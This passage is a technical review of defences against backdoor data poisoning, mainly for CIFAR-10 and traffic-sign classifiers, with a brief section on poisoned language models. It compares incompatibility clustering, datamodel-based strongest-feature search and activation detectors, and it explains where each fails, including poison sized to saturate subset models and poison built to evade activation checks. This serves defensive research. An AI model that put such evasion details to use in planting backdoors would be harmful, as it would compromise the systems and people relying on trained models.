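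The clean models form a majority, so the poisoned models' votes don't matter as long as the clean models recognise one another's data. That is an additional assumption, because even if clean and poisoned data are incompatible, training on one clean cluster may not help with another.

In the experiments, Jin and colleagues voted on single images instead of whole clusters, which makes sense because the clusters could not all be pure. They ran the clustering three times on CIFAR-10, with eight clusters each time, and trained 24 models. An image stayed in the dataset if the label the models gave it most often matched its own. It also stayed if its loss was in the lower half of its class. The second rule keeps clean images that are easy to learn, but it could also keep easy poisoned ones.

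The two stages provide different amounts of evidence about persistence across models. Each ISPL iteration starts from the previous one's parameters, so a low loss in the fifth iteration is not independent of the fourth. The voting models do not inherit those parameters, and each trains on its own cluster for 40 passes. Each of the three runs divides up the whole dataset again, so an image normally belongs to three of the 24 clusters, and the other 21 models vote on it without having trained on it. Some of those 21 may still have trained on other images with the same trigger. If the clustering puts all the poison into one cluster per run, three of the 24 models learn the backdoor and the rest outvote them, but if the poison is spread across most of the clusters, most of the models learn it.

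Finally, Jin and colleagues train a new model on the images that survived the vote. Every five passes, they replace its training set with the images whose labels match its current predictions, which recovers clean images the vote had rejected. This step improved accuracy on clean data but had little effect on how much poison remained.

The method needs little computing for one based on retraining. It makes 40 passes over an eighth of the data, 24 times, which is equivalent to 120 passes over the full dataset. An ordinary model in these experiments trained for 100. The clustering and the final training add to the 120. Lin and colleagues needed thousands of models, although they were estimating the effect of every individual image.

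### Are poisoned and clean data really incompatible?

Jin and colleagues prove that complete incompatibility in both directions is possible for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They construct two-dimensional clean and poisoned data that satisfy the definition, and show how to rescale and rotate the construction or place it in a space with more dimensions. This shows that the theorem's condition can be met, but photographs and deep networks might still fail to meet it.

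So they also measured it on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on clean images and compared the error on clean images without poisoned images in the training pool, ε(C; α), to the error with them, ε(C | P; α). They then reversed the roles to test whether adding clean images lowers the error on poisoned ones. They ran both comparisons for small patches with changed labels, larger watermarks with changed labels, and three clean-label attacks.

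The poison generally made the networks worse on clean data, and the damage increased with the amount of poison. Jin and colleagues report that incompatibility held in most individual scenarios, with small deviations.

The attacks affected different classes, which the averages don't show. When the attacker changed the labels, accuracy suffered on the source class, the one the attacker had taken the images from. If some ships are labelled "frog", a network will learn to recognise ships less well. With the clean-label attacks, accuracy on the poisoned class rose as the attacker added poison, while accuracy on the other classes fell. Training on distorted pictures of airplanes labelled "airplane" makes the network give that answer more often, so it recognises more airplanes but also mistakes more birds for them.

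### The results for 165 attacks

Jin and colleagues attacked two datasets in their main evaluation. They used PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-32 on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The small triggers fit within three by three pixels. The watermarks were eight-by-eight-pixel pictures, such as a peace sign or a group of bullet holes, blended into the upper left corner. The clean-label attacks came from other researchers' earlier work. Each distorts the images in one of three ways and puts a checkerboard patch in each corner.

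A defence counted as successful if the final model's median attack success rate over three runs was below 1%. The defence succeeded against 134 of the 165 attacks. The table's breakdown comes from counting the published results for each attack.

| Attack | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small trigger, one class to another | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 22 of 24 |
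| CIFAR-10, small trigger, nine classes to one | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger, all classes to all | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 41 of 45 |
| Traffic signs, small trigger | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 17 of 24 |
| Traffic signs, watermark | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 22 of 24 |
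| All attacks | 50 of 55 | 48 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 134 of 165 |

The percentages need some care. In most rows they refer to the size of a single class, so 20% on CIFAR-10 means 1,000 poisoned images. In the all-to-all attacks, each class has its own false label (every airplane with the trigger becomes a dog, every car a frog, and so on), and the attacker poisons the given share of every class. There, 20% means 10,000 images. (One of the 41 clean-label successes is a borderline case, with a rate that rounds to 1.0%.)

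In 29 of the 165 cases, the attack success rate was below 1% even without a defence. Excluding those, the defence stopped 105 of 136 attacks (77%), which is still a good result for a method that uses no information about the trigger or the amount of poison. Three rival defences that Jin and colleagues ran on the 24 attacks in the first row stopped far fewer.

On CIFAR-10, models trained with the defence classified roughly 91% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93% for a model trained only on clean data. The defence discarded about 3,100 to 4,200 clean images out of 50,000. Accuracy on traffic signs hardly changed.

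In 14 of the defence's 31 failures, the attack success rate remained above 60%. At the highest poison rate, four of the eight watermark attacks on CIFAR-10 kept a success rate above 70%, and between 711 and 928 of each attack's 1,000 poisoned images remained in the cleaned dataset. With the small triggers at the same rate, fewer than 120 remained in seven of the eight cases, but 981 remained in the eighth, a bird-to-dog attack. A vote would be expected to produce such all-or-nothing results, because the voters without the backdoor reject nearly all the poison while only a few others have it, but nearly all the poison passes once most voters have the backdoor.

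The watermark may be harder to remove because it is easier to learn. Even at the 5% rate, it fooled undefended models at least 45% of the time for every pair of classes, whereas the success rate of the small triggers ranged from 1% to 82%. A cluster with relatively few watermarked images could then be enough to give its model the backdoor. But this can't be the full explanation, because on traffic signs the watermarks were easier to remove than the small triggers. Two pairs of signs accounted for six of the seven failures with small triggers, and for those pairs the defence seems to have removed no poisoned images.

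Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the number of clusters on three of the CIFAR-10 attacks, without the final training step that recovers clean images. With a single cluster of 96% of the data, the average attack success rate was 34.5%. With eight clusters it was 7.9%, and with sixteen it was 8.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.6% with one cluster to 87.1% with eight and 84.2% with sixteen. Most of the protection therefore came from dividing the data, but going from eight clusters to sixteen reduced accuracy without improving protection. The choice of α mattered less, as values between 1/4 and 1 all worked reasonably well. Even α = 1 was usable because ISPL stops training long before the network can memorise its sample.

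The method also worked on larger photographs. It stopped 21 of 24 attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, with the settings from CIFAR-10 unchanged. The defence still succeeded in 20 of 24 scenarios when the attacker knew the clustering algorithm and planned the poison around it, compared with 22 when the attacker didn't.

An outside evaluator tested the 2021 version on traffic signs, with poison rates from 1% to 10%. The attack success rate was between 1.5% and 3.3%, both for a standard dirty-label attack and for one designed to evade detectors that use a model's activations. These rates are low, but all exceed the 1% threshold that Jin and colleagues later adopted.

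### If the poison helps, or outnumbers the clean data

Clean-label poison is the obvious candidate for breaking the theorem's assumption of complete incompatibility, which requires that training on poison not help a model with any part of the clean data. Because the labels are correct, the poisoned images might well help, and measurements on CIFAR-10 show that they do for the class under attack. This violates the assumption even if the poison harms performance on the clean data as a whole. A mixture of poisoned and clean airplanes could therefore have a lower self-expansion error than either group alone.

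Jin and colleagues can give an empirical answer. The defence succeeded against 41 of the 45 clean-label attacks, but 13 of the 45 did not work even on an undefended model, so the more informative figure is 28 of 32.

The defence protected the model without removing most of the poison. In one attack on the horse class at the 20% rate, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.4%, yet 732 of the 1,000 poisoned images were still in the training data. The number of images left cannot explain the result, because 500 poisoned images of the same kind had given an undefended model a success rate of 22.1%. The result probably depends on which images remained. The voters keep an image if they can recognise what it shows, and a model that can recognise a horse from its shape is unlikely to rely on a checkerboard in the corner. The images they reject are distorted so heavily that the trigger is the best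 clue to the label. If so, the defence protects the model by removing the poisoned images that do the damage, but it doesn't give an investigator a list of what the attacker altered.

The vote can also mistake rare clean data for poison if it resembles nothing else in the dataset. In the 2021 version, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they risk removing entire classes by mistake. The rules that keep some images from every class reduce this risk, but they don't protect a rare type of object within a large class. The two points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 may understate the harm to an application in which unusual cases matter most.

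The method works only if less than half of the data is poisoned, because it relies on a vote. If the poisoned clusters held 55 of the 100 examples, they would win the vote and the defender would discard the clean data. Incompatibility is symmetrical, so it can divide the dataset into two groups, but only their sizes indicate which group is the attacker's. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a defence that instead identifies the attacker's group using a small set of examples independently verified as clean or poisoned. The defender then doesn't have to trust the majority, but does need verified examples, which the strict setting of Jin and colleagues rules out.

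Poisoning half of the data would be hard for an attacker who adds material to a large collection from the web, but much easier in a small dataset with a handful of contributors. The experiments also show that a defender can't assume the defence will work whenever less than half of the data is poisoned. In the all-to-all attacks, the defence failed in two of four cases with 10% of the dataset poisoned and in two of four with 20%. In both failures at 20%, it left about 9,000 of the 10,000 poisoned images in place.

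Compatibility also depends on the training procedure, so the defender has to use the same procedure to clean the data and to train the final model. Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack whose poisoned images contain no visible patch, succeeded 49.1% of the time with its inventors' training settings. With Jin and colleagues' settings, it succeeded only 4.5% of the time on an undefended model with the same architecture. Jin and colleagues then cleaned the data with their own settings and trained the final model with the inventors' settings. Poisoned images that had been harmless under the first settings remained in the data and took effect under the second. The attack succeeded 14.1% of the time, well below 49.1% but still well above the 2.4% for a model trained only on clean data.

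## Searching for the strongest feature across 100,000 models

Incompatibility clustering assumes that poisoned data doesn't help a model on clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger affects a model's output more than any natural feature found in the same number of images. Their method estimates how much each training image affects every other one, then searches for the group whose members support each other most. They also argue that a defender has to make some assumption of this kind, because no one can tell from the data alone what counts as a trigger.

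### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Statisticians who work with contaminated data usually assume that the clean part follows a distribution with known properties, such as rare extreme values. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. To show why this matters, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger even though a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and "cat" is its correct label.

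An attacker can sometimes change a model's answer without altering its training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made models more likely to answer "deer".

Suppose one person photographs real cats in hats, and another pastes the hats in so well that the two sets of files are identical. A detector that uses only the files must flag the same images in both, so it is wrong about at least one of the datasets. This is a demonstration, not a formal impossibility theorem. A red square on 500 mislabelled frogs may still be detectable, since a defender can reasonably assume that natural data contains nothing like it. A defender could also use other information, such as who uploaded each image. The tennis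 ball example shows separately that a model can have a weakness that looks like a backdoor when nobody has poisoned its data.

If every defence needs an assumption, each will fail where its assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues also apply this reasoning to Deep Partition Aggregation. The method's guarantee is useful only if the features that identify an image occur in more training images than the attacker can alter, and many useful features are too rare to meet this condition.

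### What makes a feature strong

In this method a feature is any function φ that gives a yes or no for an image, such as whether it contains a red square. The support of the feature, Φ(S), is the set of training images for which the answer is yes. The output function g gives the average result on images with the feature when a model has trained on exactly k of them:

g_φ(k) = E[f(z; S′) given that |Φ(S′)| = k and z ∉ S′].

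Here z is a random image from the support, S′ is a random subset of the training data, and f(z; S′) is the margin that a model trained on S′ gets on z. The margin is the model's raw score for z's label in the dataset ("airplane" for a frog with a red square) minus its highest score for any other label. The formula leaves z out of the training subset because a model can memorise any image it trains on.

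Feature strength is the gain from one more example:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

If the average margin on red-square images is 1.20 after training on 250 of them and 1.22 after training on 251, the strength at 250 is 0.02. A feature such as "sky" has almost no strength, because training on one more picture with sky in it changes the average margin very little.

In the red-square experiment, the steady rise in margin means that the trigger had positive strength throughout the range that Khaddaj and colleagues plotted. (The published plot covers 24 to 52 poisoned images per subset, not the 250 or so expected in half of that dataset, so it may come from a run with less poison.)

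### Is the trigger really the strongest?

The central assumption compares the trigger φ_p with every other feature φ that appears in the same number of training images, p:

s_φp(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp).

In this formula, α is the fraction of the data that each subset model trains on, and δ is some positive gap. With 750 poisoned images and random halves of the data, the comparison is at k = 375.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by linking it to the attack's success. Without poisoned examples, a model should rarely give the attacker's label to triggered images, so g(0) is small. If the attack works, g(p) is large. By the mean value theorem, the curve must then be steep somewhere between 0 and p.

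That is true, but "somewhere" need not be αp. Suppose 500 poisoned images raise the margin from −6 to 6. The average strength is 12/500 = 0.024 per image. But the whole rise could come from the first 100 images, at 0.12 each, in which case the strength at 250 would be zero. Adding poison can also lower the average. If 2,500 images produce the same total rise, the average is 0.0048.

The theorem also can't rule out a natural feature of the same size with a steeper curve. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This reply seems hasty, because a defender who removes the pictures of tennis balls loses useful data, while the attacker's trigger, even if only the second-strongest feature, still lets the attacker control some predictions. A feature's strength at one value of k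 also differs from the success of an attack that uses all p images.

Making a trigger bigger or bolder does not always make it more effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear classifiers and finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger size, with similar behaviour in experiments on ResNet-18.

### Predicting a margin from a list of training images

A defender could measure the strength of a known feature by counting how many of its examples fell into each subset. To search for an unknown feature, Khaddaj and colleagues need to estimate the strength of any group of images without training more models. They use datamodels, which predict a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method.

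A datamodel for an image z is the formula

f(z; S′) ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + constant,

where x_i is 1 if training image i is in the subset S′ and 0 if it isn't. The weight w_i is the predicted change in the margin on z when image i joins the training set. To find the weights, the defender trains many models on random subsets of a fixed size, records the margin each gives on z, and fits the formula with LASSO, the same regression that Lin and colleagues use.

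Khaddaj and colleagues fit a separate datamodel for every image in the training set, so they don't need a known error to start from. Each fit uses only the models that didn't train on that image, which is about 50,000 of the 100,000 if each model trains on half the data.

Ilyas and colleagues found that a linear formula described the training of a neural network surprisingly well in their tests, though they say they have little theoretical justification for it. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the resulting datamodels to predict margins for new halves. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, each averaged over 100 networks trained on the same half. The LASSO penalty was essential, since datamodels fitted without it to 300,000 networks gave worse predictions than datamodels fitted with it to 10,000.

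The search for poison also requires accurate predictions of the effect of removing whole groups of images. Ilyas and colleagues tested such predictions by removing between 10 and 1,280 selected images from CIFAR-10 and retraining. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

Another of their results is less encouraging for the strongest-feature assumption. They used datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make models misclassify a given test image. For a fifth of the 300 test images they tried, that set had fewer than 40 images, so small groups of clean images can also have large effects. But these groups were chosen for their effect on one test image, and their members may not support one another as red-square images do.

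### From weights to suspects

Putting the datamodels side by side gives a table W with a row and a column for every training image. Column j holds the weights that predict the margin on image j, and row i holds the effects of image i on all the others. For CIFAR-10, W has 2.5 billion entries. The diagonal is zero because each image's datamodel uses only models that weren't trained on that image.

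A list v marks a group of p suspects with 1s and the other n − p images with 0s. The score of the group is h(v)ᵀWv, where

h(v) = v/p − (1 − v)/(n − p).

It can be computed by hand as a sum over the members of the group. Each member's term is the average weight on that member from the group minus the average weight on that member from everyone else.

This works as a measure of strength because all the subsets have the same size. A subset with one more member of the group must have one fewer outsider, so the predicted change in margin is the average weight of a member minus the average weight of an outsider. The score adds these changes up instead of averaging them, which makes no difference when comparing groups of the same size.

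Suppose two of six training images, A and B, are poisoned. A and B each have a weight of 0.4 on the other, each image has a weight of zero on itself, and every other weight is 0.05.

| Group | First member | Second member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both poisoned) | (0 + 0.4)/2 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C and D (both clean) | (0 + 0.05)/2 − 0.05 = −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.05 |
| A and C (mixed) | (0 + 0.05)/2 − (0.4 + 3 × 0.05)/4 = −0.1125 | −0.025 | about −0.14 |

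The poisoned pair does best by a wide margin. The mixed pair does worse than the clean one because B, the image with the largest effect on A, is outside the group and counts against it.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the unique best group if the trigger is the strongest feature and the datamodels are accurate enough. The condition is δ > 2pC√ε · n^(1/4), where ε bounds the mean squared error of the datamodels and C is a constant. This is very demanding. With p = 750 poisoned images among n = 50,000, the factor 2p · n^(1/4) is about 22,400, so √ε must be thousands of times smaller than the gap δ unless C is tiny.

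The gap in strength between the trigger and the next strongest feature must also be small, because any yes-or-no function counts as a feature. For example, a function that picks out 749 of the poisoned images and one clean image is nearly as strong as the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues say the definition should ideally be restricted to a class of valid features, but their search covers every group of the chosen size. The theorem explains why the search is sensible, but it probably doesn't guarantee the results of their experiments.

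### A search that often gets stuck

Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A commercial solver took several days on a single instance, even after Khaddaj and colleagues simplified the problem. The defender also doesn't know p.

The search is only approximate. It starts from a random group of a fixed size, checks every swap of one member for one outsider, and makes the swap that raises the score most. It stops when no swap raises the score. The search runs 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, which double from 10 to 5,120.

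The six-image example shows why the search has to be run so many times. Swapping C for B in the mixed pair A and C raises the score from −0.14 to 0.30, so the search finds the poisoned pair, A and B. But if the search starts from the clean pair C and D, swapping in A lowers the score from −0.05 to −0.14 and swapping in another clean image leaves it unchanged, so the search stops. Of the 15 possible starting pairs, nine lead to A and B and six get stuck on clean images.

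Counting how often each image appears still gives the right answer. A and B are each in 60% of the final pairs, and each clean image is in 20%. For the real data, Khaddaj and colleagues compute the score of image i as

s_i = Σ_k (1/k) × (number of final groups of size k that contain image i).

Each run in effect divides one point equally among the images in its final group. The defender then discards the images with the highest scores.

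This formula gives a lot of weight to small groups that the search finds repeatedly. An image would get 100 points for being in all 1,000 groups of size 10, but only about 0.2 for being in all 1,000 groups of size 5,120. This could be a problem if the dataset contains near-duplicates, which presumably raise one another's margins. Near-duplicates aren't rare in CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues asked annotators to compare test images with the training images that had the largest weights on them, and for about 10% of the test images, most annotators saw a training image from the same scene.

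### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks, all on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the poisoned data. The four dirty-label attacks combined two triggers with two poison rates. Of the four clean-label attacks, two distorted the images before adding the trigger and two only added it. Some attacks used a fixed pattern in the top left corner, and others used a three-part trigger, with one part on each poisoned training image and all three on the test images.

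The table gives two AUROCs for each attack. For the first, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's strength on every training image, then checked whether the poisoned images had higher values than the clean ones. The second AUROC is for the search's scores, which don't use the list. The last two columns describe a new model trained without the top-scoring 10% of images (20% for attack 2).

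| Attack | Poison rate | Attack success, no defence | AUROC, poison known | AUROC, search | Attack success after removal | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4% | 60.9% (99.3% with smaller subsets) | 92.3% (smaller subsets) | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
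| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| 7. Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.6% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 3.4% | 2.1 |

Khaddaj and colleagues take the high AUROCs obtained when the poison is known as a sign that the trigger is the strongest feature. But these AUROCs show only that poisoned images respond to the poison more than clean images do, without comparing the trigger to other features. A list of 750 pictures of a rare kind of airplane might also get a high AUROC if someone supplied the list in advance. Testing the assumption directly would require comparing the trigger's strength with that of many natural groups of the same size.

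The search is a harder test because natural groups can also score highly. It did well on six attacks but much worse on attacks 3 and 4, where the AUROC fell from about 98% to 74.4% and 80.2%. Either the search failed to find the highest-scoring groups, or some natural groups scored higher than the poison. Comparing the true poisoned group's score with those of the groups the search returned would help show which.

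More successful attacks also weren't always easier to find. Attack 5 worked on fewer than one in six triggered images, but its AUROCs were 99.9% and 93.4%. Attack 4 worked almost every time and had one of the lowest AUROCs for the search.

Removing the top-scoring images nevertheless stopped all eight attacks. Afterwards, the attacks' success rates were between 0.8% and 3.6%, and some of those successes must be ordinary mistakes. A model without a backdoor that gets 15% of images wrong, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would give the attacker's label to about 1.7% of images. Adding the trigger to the test images reduced the new models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

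The defence didn't need to remove all the poison. In attack 3, the AUROC was only 74.4%, so at least 130 or so of the 750 poisoned images must have been outside the 5,000 that Khaddaj and colleagues removed. The remaining poisoned images may have been too few to matter, since even all 750 produced a success rate of only about 50%.

The defense lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points, or 2.3 on average. In several of the experiments, most of the removed images were clean. In attack 1, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images would have been clean even with a perfect ranking.

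(The poison rate for attack 8 is puzzling. A clean-label attack alters only images of the target class, and 10% of CIFAR-10 would be every image in that class. Given the high AUROC, removing the top 5,000 images should then have deleted most of the class and cost far more than two points of accuracy. The rate may refer to a smaller total.)

### When every subset model has the backdoor

In attack 2, the AUROC with the poison known was only 60.9% at first, not far above chance. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 images, so each random half contained about 1,250 of them. Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the margin on triggered images for subsets with 1,228 to 1,242 poisoned images, and the line was flat. Every model had already learned the backdoor about as well as it was going to, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference. The feature strength in that range was therefore essentially zero,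 even though the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time.

They then trained the models on random 30% subsets, which contain about 750 poisoned images each. The strength rose and the AUROC jumped to 99.3%. Both runs used the same poisoned dataset, so the assumption failed at one value of k and held at another.

Ilyas and colleagues described the same effect for clean images, such as typical photographs of a plane against a blue sky. When the subsets are large, the datamodel gives each of these photographs almost no weight, even if together they matter a lot.

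Smaller subsets can make it harder to identify the influence of a few training images. If an unusual image depends on only three or four of them, a small subset will usually leave those out along with many others, so it is hard to determine by regression which of the missing images mattered. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect the best subset size to be smaller for large groups of images than for small ones. As with Lin and colleagues' method, a defender who doesn't know the size of the attack has to try several fractions, but here each fraction needs its own collection of models. Using smaller subsets doesn't necessarily save computing time. Ilyas and colleagues trained 750,000 networks on 20% subsets of CIFAR-10, compared with 300,000 on halves.

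Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem using the true list of poisoned images. A real defender wouldn't have that list, so they couldn't compute an AUROC to find out that their ranking of suspects was useless. They could look for images whose scores change sharply from one fraction to another, but rare clean images would probably behave that way too. Knowing the poison rate wouldn't be enough to choose the fraction, because attack 4 had the same rate as attack 2 but gave an AUROC of 97.7% with random halves.

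The decision to remove 20% of the images instead of 10% in attack 2 also relied on knowing that there was a lot of poison. That run lost the most clean accuracy of any in the table.

An attacker who knows the sampling fraction could try to exploit this by adding enough poison to saturate the subset models. The defender can respond with smaller subsets, and a larger attack is easier to notice in other ways. However, the attack in this experiment needed only 5% of the dataset.

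### The cost, and some cheaper estimates

Training one ResNet-9 took about 40 seconds. Khaddaj and colleagues used 16 V100 graphics processors, each training three models at once, so training the 100,000 models for each experiment took roughly a day. The regressions and the search took additional time.

Each model made 24 passes over half the data, so together they made the equivalent of 1.2 million passes over the full dataset. Incompatibility clustering did about as well on six of these eight attacks, and its 24 voting models need 120 passes in total. A day on 16 processors is practical for 50,000 tiny photographs, but training a large model 100,000 times is not feasible.

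Later work has greatly reduced the computation needed to estimate the weights. *TRAK* (2023) reports results comparable to datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, TRAK treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters. It computes the gradient for each example, which describes how small changes to the parameters would change the output, and compresses these gradients by random projection. It then uses the compressed gradients to estimate each training example's influence, and averages the estimates over a small number of trained models.

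*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's approximate ranking of training examples can differ significantly from the true one, although it separates large influences from small ones. That should be accurate enough for finding the few images that matter most to a prediction, but it may not be for the submatrix search, which adds up many weights that may each be small.

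Training smaller networks also saves compute. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used TRAK to estimate weights from small networks and tested how well those weights predicted a large network's outputs, measured by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses over random training subsets. On ImageNet, the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small networks were 1,000 times smaller than the large one. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when they were more than 1,000 times smaller.

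The small networks were therefore nearly as useful as the large one, but 0.21 is a weak correlation. The researchers attribute the weakness partly to the randomness of training and partly to the limits of current estimation methods. Their experiments used ordinary data, and poisoned data, especially clean-label poison, may transfer less well.

Tests on poisoned language models suggest that attribution scores that take little compute can miss a backdoor. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares removing the training examples that TRAK ranked highest with removing examples at random, using the language model Qwen3-8B. The examples removed using TRAK contained between 9.5% and 20% of the poison, depending on which output TRAK was used to explain, and the randomly removed examples contained 10.5%. In every case, the backdoor still worked about 80% of the time after retraining. *Where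 Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also reports poor results for gradient-based methods, in a test with 5,000 instructions of which 5% were poisoned. The clean and poisoned instructions in that test were nearly alike apart from a short trigger and the sentiment of the response.

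## Comparison with detectors that read one trained image classifier

A defender who can't train thousands of models can train one on the whole suspect dataset and examine its activations, usually those of the last hidden layer. These are the numbers that the layer produces for each image and from which the network computes the label. A network with the red-square backdoor labels both a real airplane and a frog with a red square as "airplane", but it uses different evidence for each, and the activations may show the difference.

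Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label separate in the model's activations, even if the images themselves do not. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about such a defence can design poison that violates this assumption.

### Looking for two groups in one class

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced activation clustering in 2018. The defender trains a network on all the data and collects its activations for the images in each class, such as those labelled "airplane". The k-means algorithm then splits each class's activations into two groups, so that each image's activations are closer to the average of their own group than to the average of the other. If a class splits cleanly, the defender treats the smaller group as poison, removes it and retrains.

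The weak point is deciding whether a split is meaningful, because k-means with two groups splits even a clean class, perhaps into airplanes in the sky and airplanes on the ground. One common check is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the images are to their own group than to the other one.

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, gives each image a score instead of assigning it to a group. It works on one class at a time:

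1. Train a network on all the data and record the activations r_i of each image i in the class.
2. Subtract the class average r̄ from each r_i. The results are the centred activations.
3. Find the top singular direction v, the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((r_i − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain. Tran and colleagues suggest removing 1.5 times the largest amount of poison the defender expects.

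To see why v should point towards the poison, suppose that 5% of a class is poisoned, the poisoned and clean images each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their averages are 12 units apart. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between their averages, where ε is the poisoned share and d is the distance between the averages. Here this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or about 6.8, so the variance is about 7.8 along this line and 1 in every other direction. The line is therefore the top singular direction. Poisoned images have an average score of about 131 and clean ones about 1.4.

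The method fails if clean images vary a lot for some other reason. With 1% poison instead of 5%, the variance along the line between the groups is only 2.4. If clean airplanes have a variance of 9 in another direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ in colour, that direction becomes v and the scores rank airplanes by background.

SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in all directions. In the example, whitening reduces the background's variance from 9 to 1 and leaves a variance of 2.4 along the line to the poison, which is now the direction of greatest variance. SPECTRE then scores images by how far they lie along the directions where the variance is still too high.

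Whitening works only if the defender rescales by the variance of the clean images. Rescaling by the variance of the whole class would also flatten the poison's direction, leaving nothing to detect. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which estimate the average and spread of the majority even when part of the data is corrupt. Like spectral signatures, it needs a poison rate to decide how many images to remove.

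Neural Cleanse, another frequent baseline, detects poisoned models rather than poisoned data. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest pixel change that, when applied to any image, makes the model assign it to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the change is probably a trigger. This can expose a backdoor in a model that someone else trained, but it doesn't directly show which training images caused it. Neural Cleanse also assumes a small trigger, but the pasted hats that Khaddaj and colleagues used on ImageNet are not small.

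### Twenty-four attacks by Jin and colleagues

Jin and colleagues compared incompatibility clustering with three earlier defences on their 24 standard dirty-label attacks, which use small triggers and relabel images from one CIFAR-10 class as another. Incompatibility clustering, which discards images that models trained on other parts of the data tend to reject, reduced the attack success rate below 1% in 22 of the attacks. Activation clustering did so in five and spectral signatures in one. A defence that repeatedly retrains without the highest-loss examples did so in three, and its rate in a fourth rounds to 1.0%.

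Activation clustering stopped only the five weakest of the 24 attacks. On an undefended model, those five succeeded between 1.4% and 17.2% of the time, while the other 19 all succeeded more than 40% of the time. Incompatibility clustering stopped 17 of those 19.

Spectral signatures failed even when Jin and colleagues removed far more images than the attacker had poisoned. In one attack, the attacker added a trigger to 250 bird images and labelled them "dog". Removing the top-scoring 20% of every class took out about 1,050 images labelled "dog", but the attack still succeeded 81.7% of the time, the same rate as with no defence.

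Part of this may be due to the training settings. When Jin and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data instead of 100, the number of attacks that spectral signatures stopped rose from one to nine out of 24. Incompatibility clustering was still the best of the four, but a baseline that changes this much with training length isn't a very stable point of comparison.

### Eight attacks by Khaddaj and colleagues

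Khaddaj and colleagues compared all three activation-based detectors with incompatibility clustering and their own search for the strongest feature. The table shows accuracy on triggered images for the eight attacks described earlier. A model with no backdoor would score about 86%. There are no SPECTRE results for attacks 2 and 4.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest-feature search |
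|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | – | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | – | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
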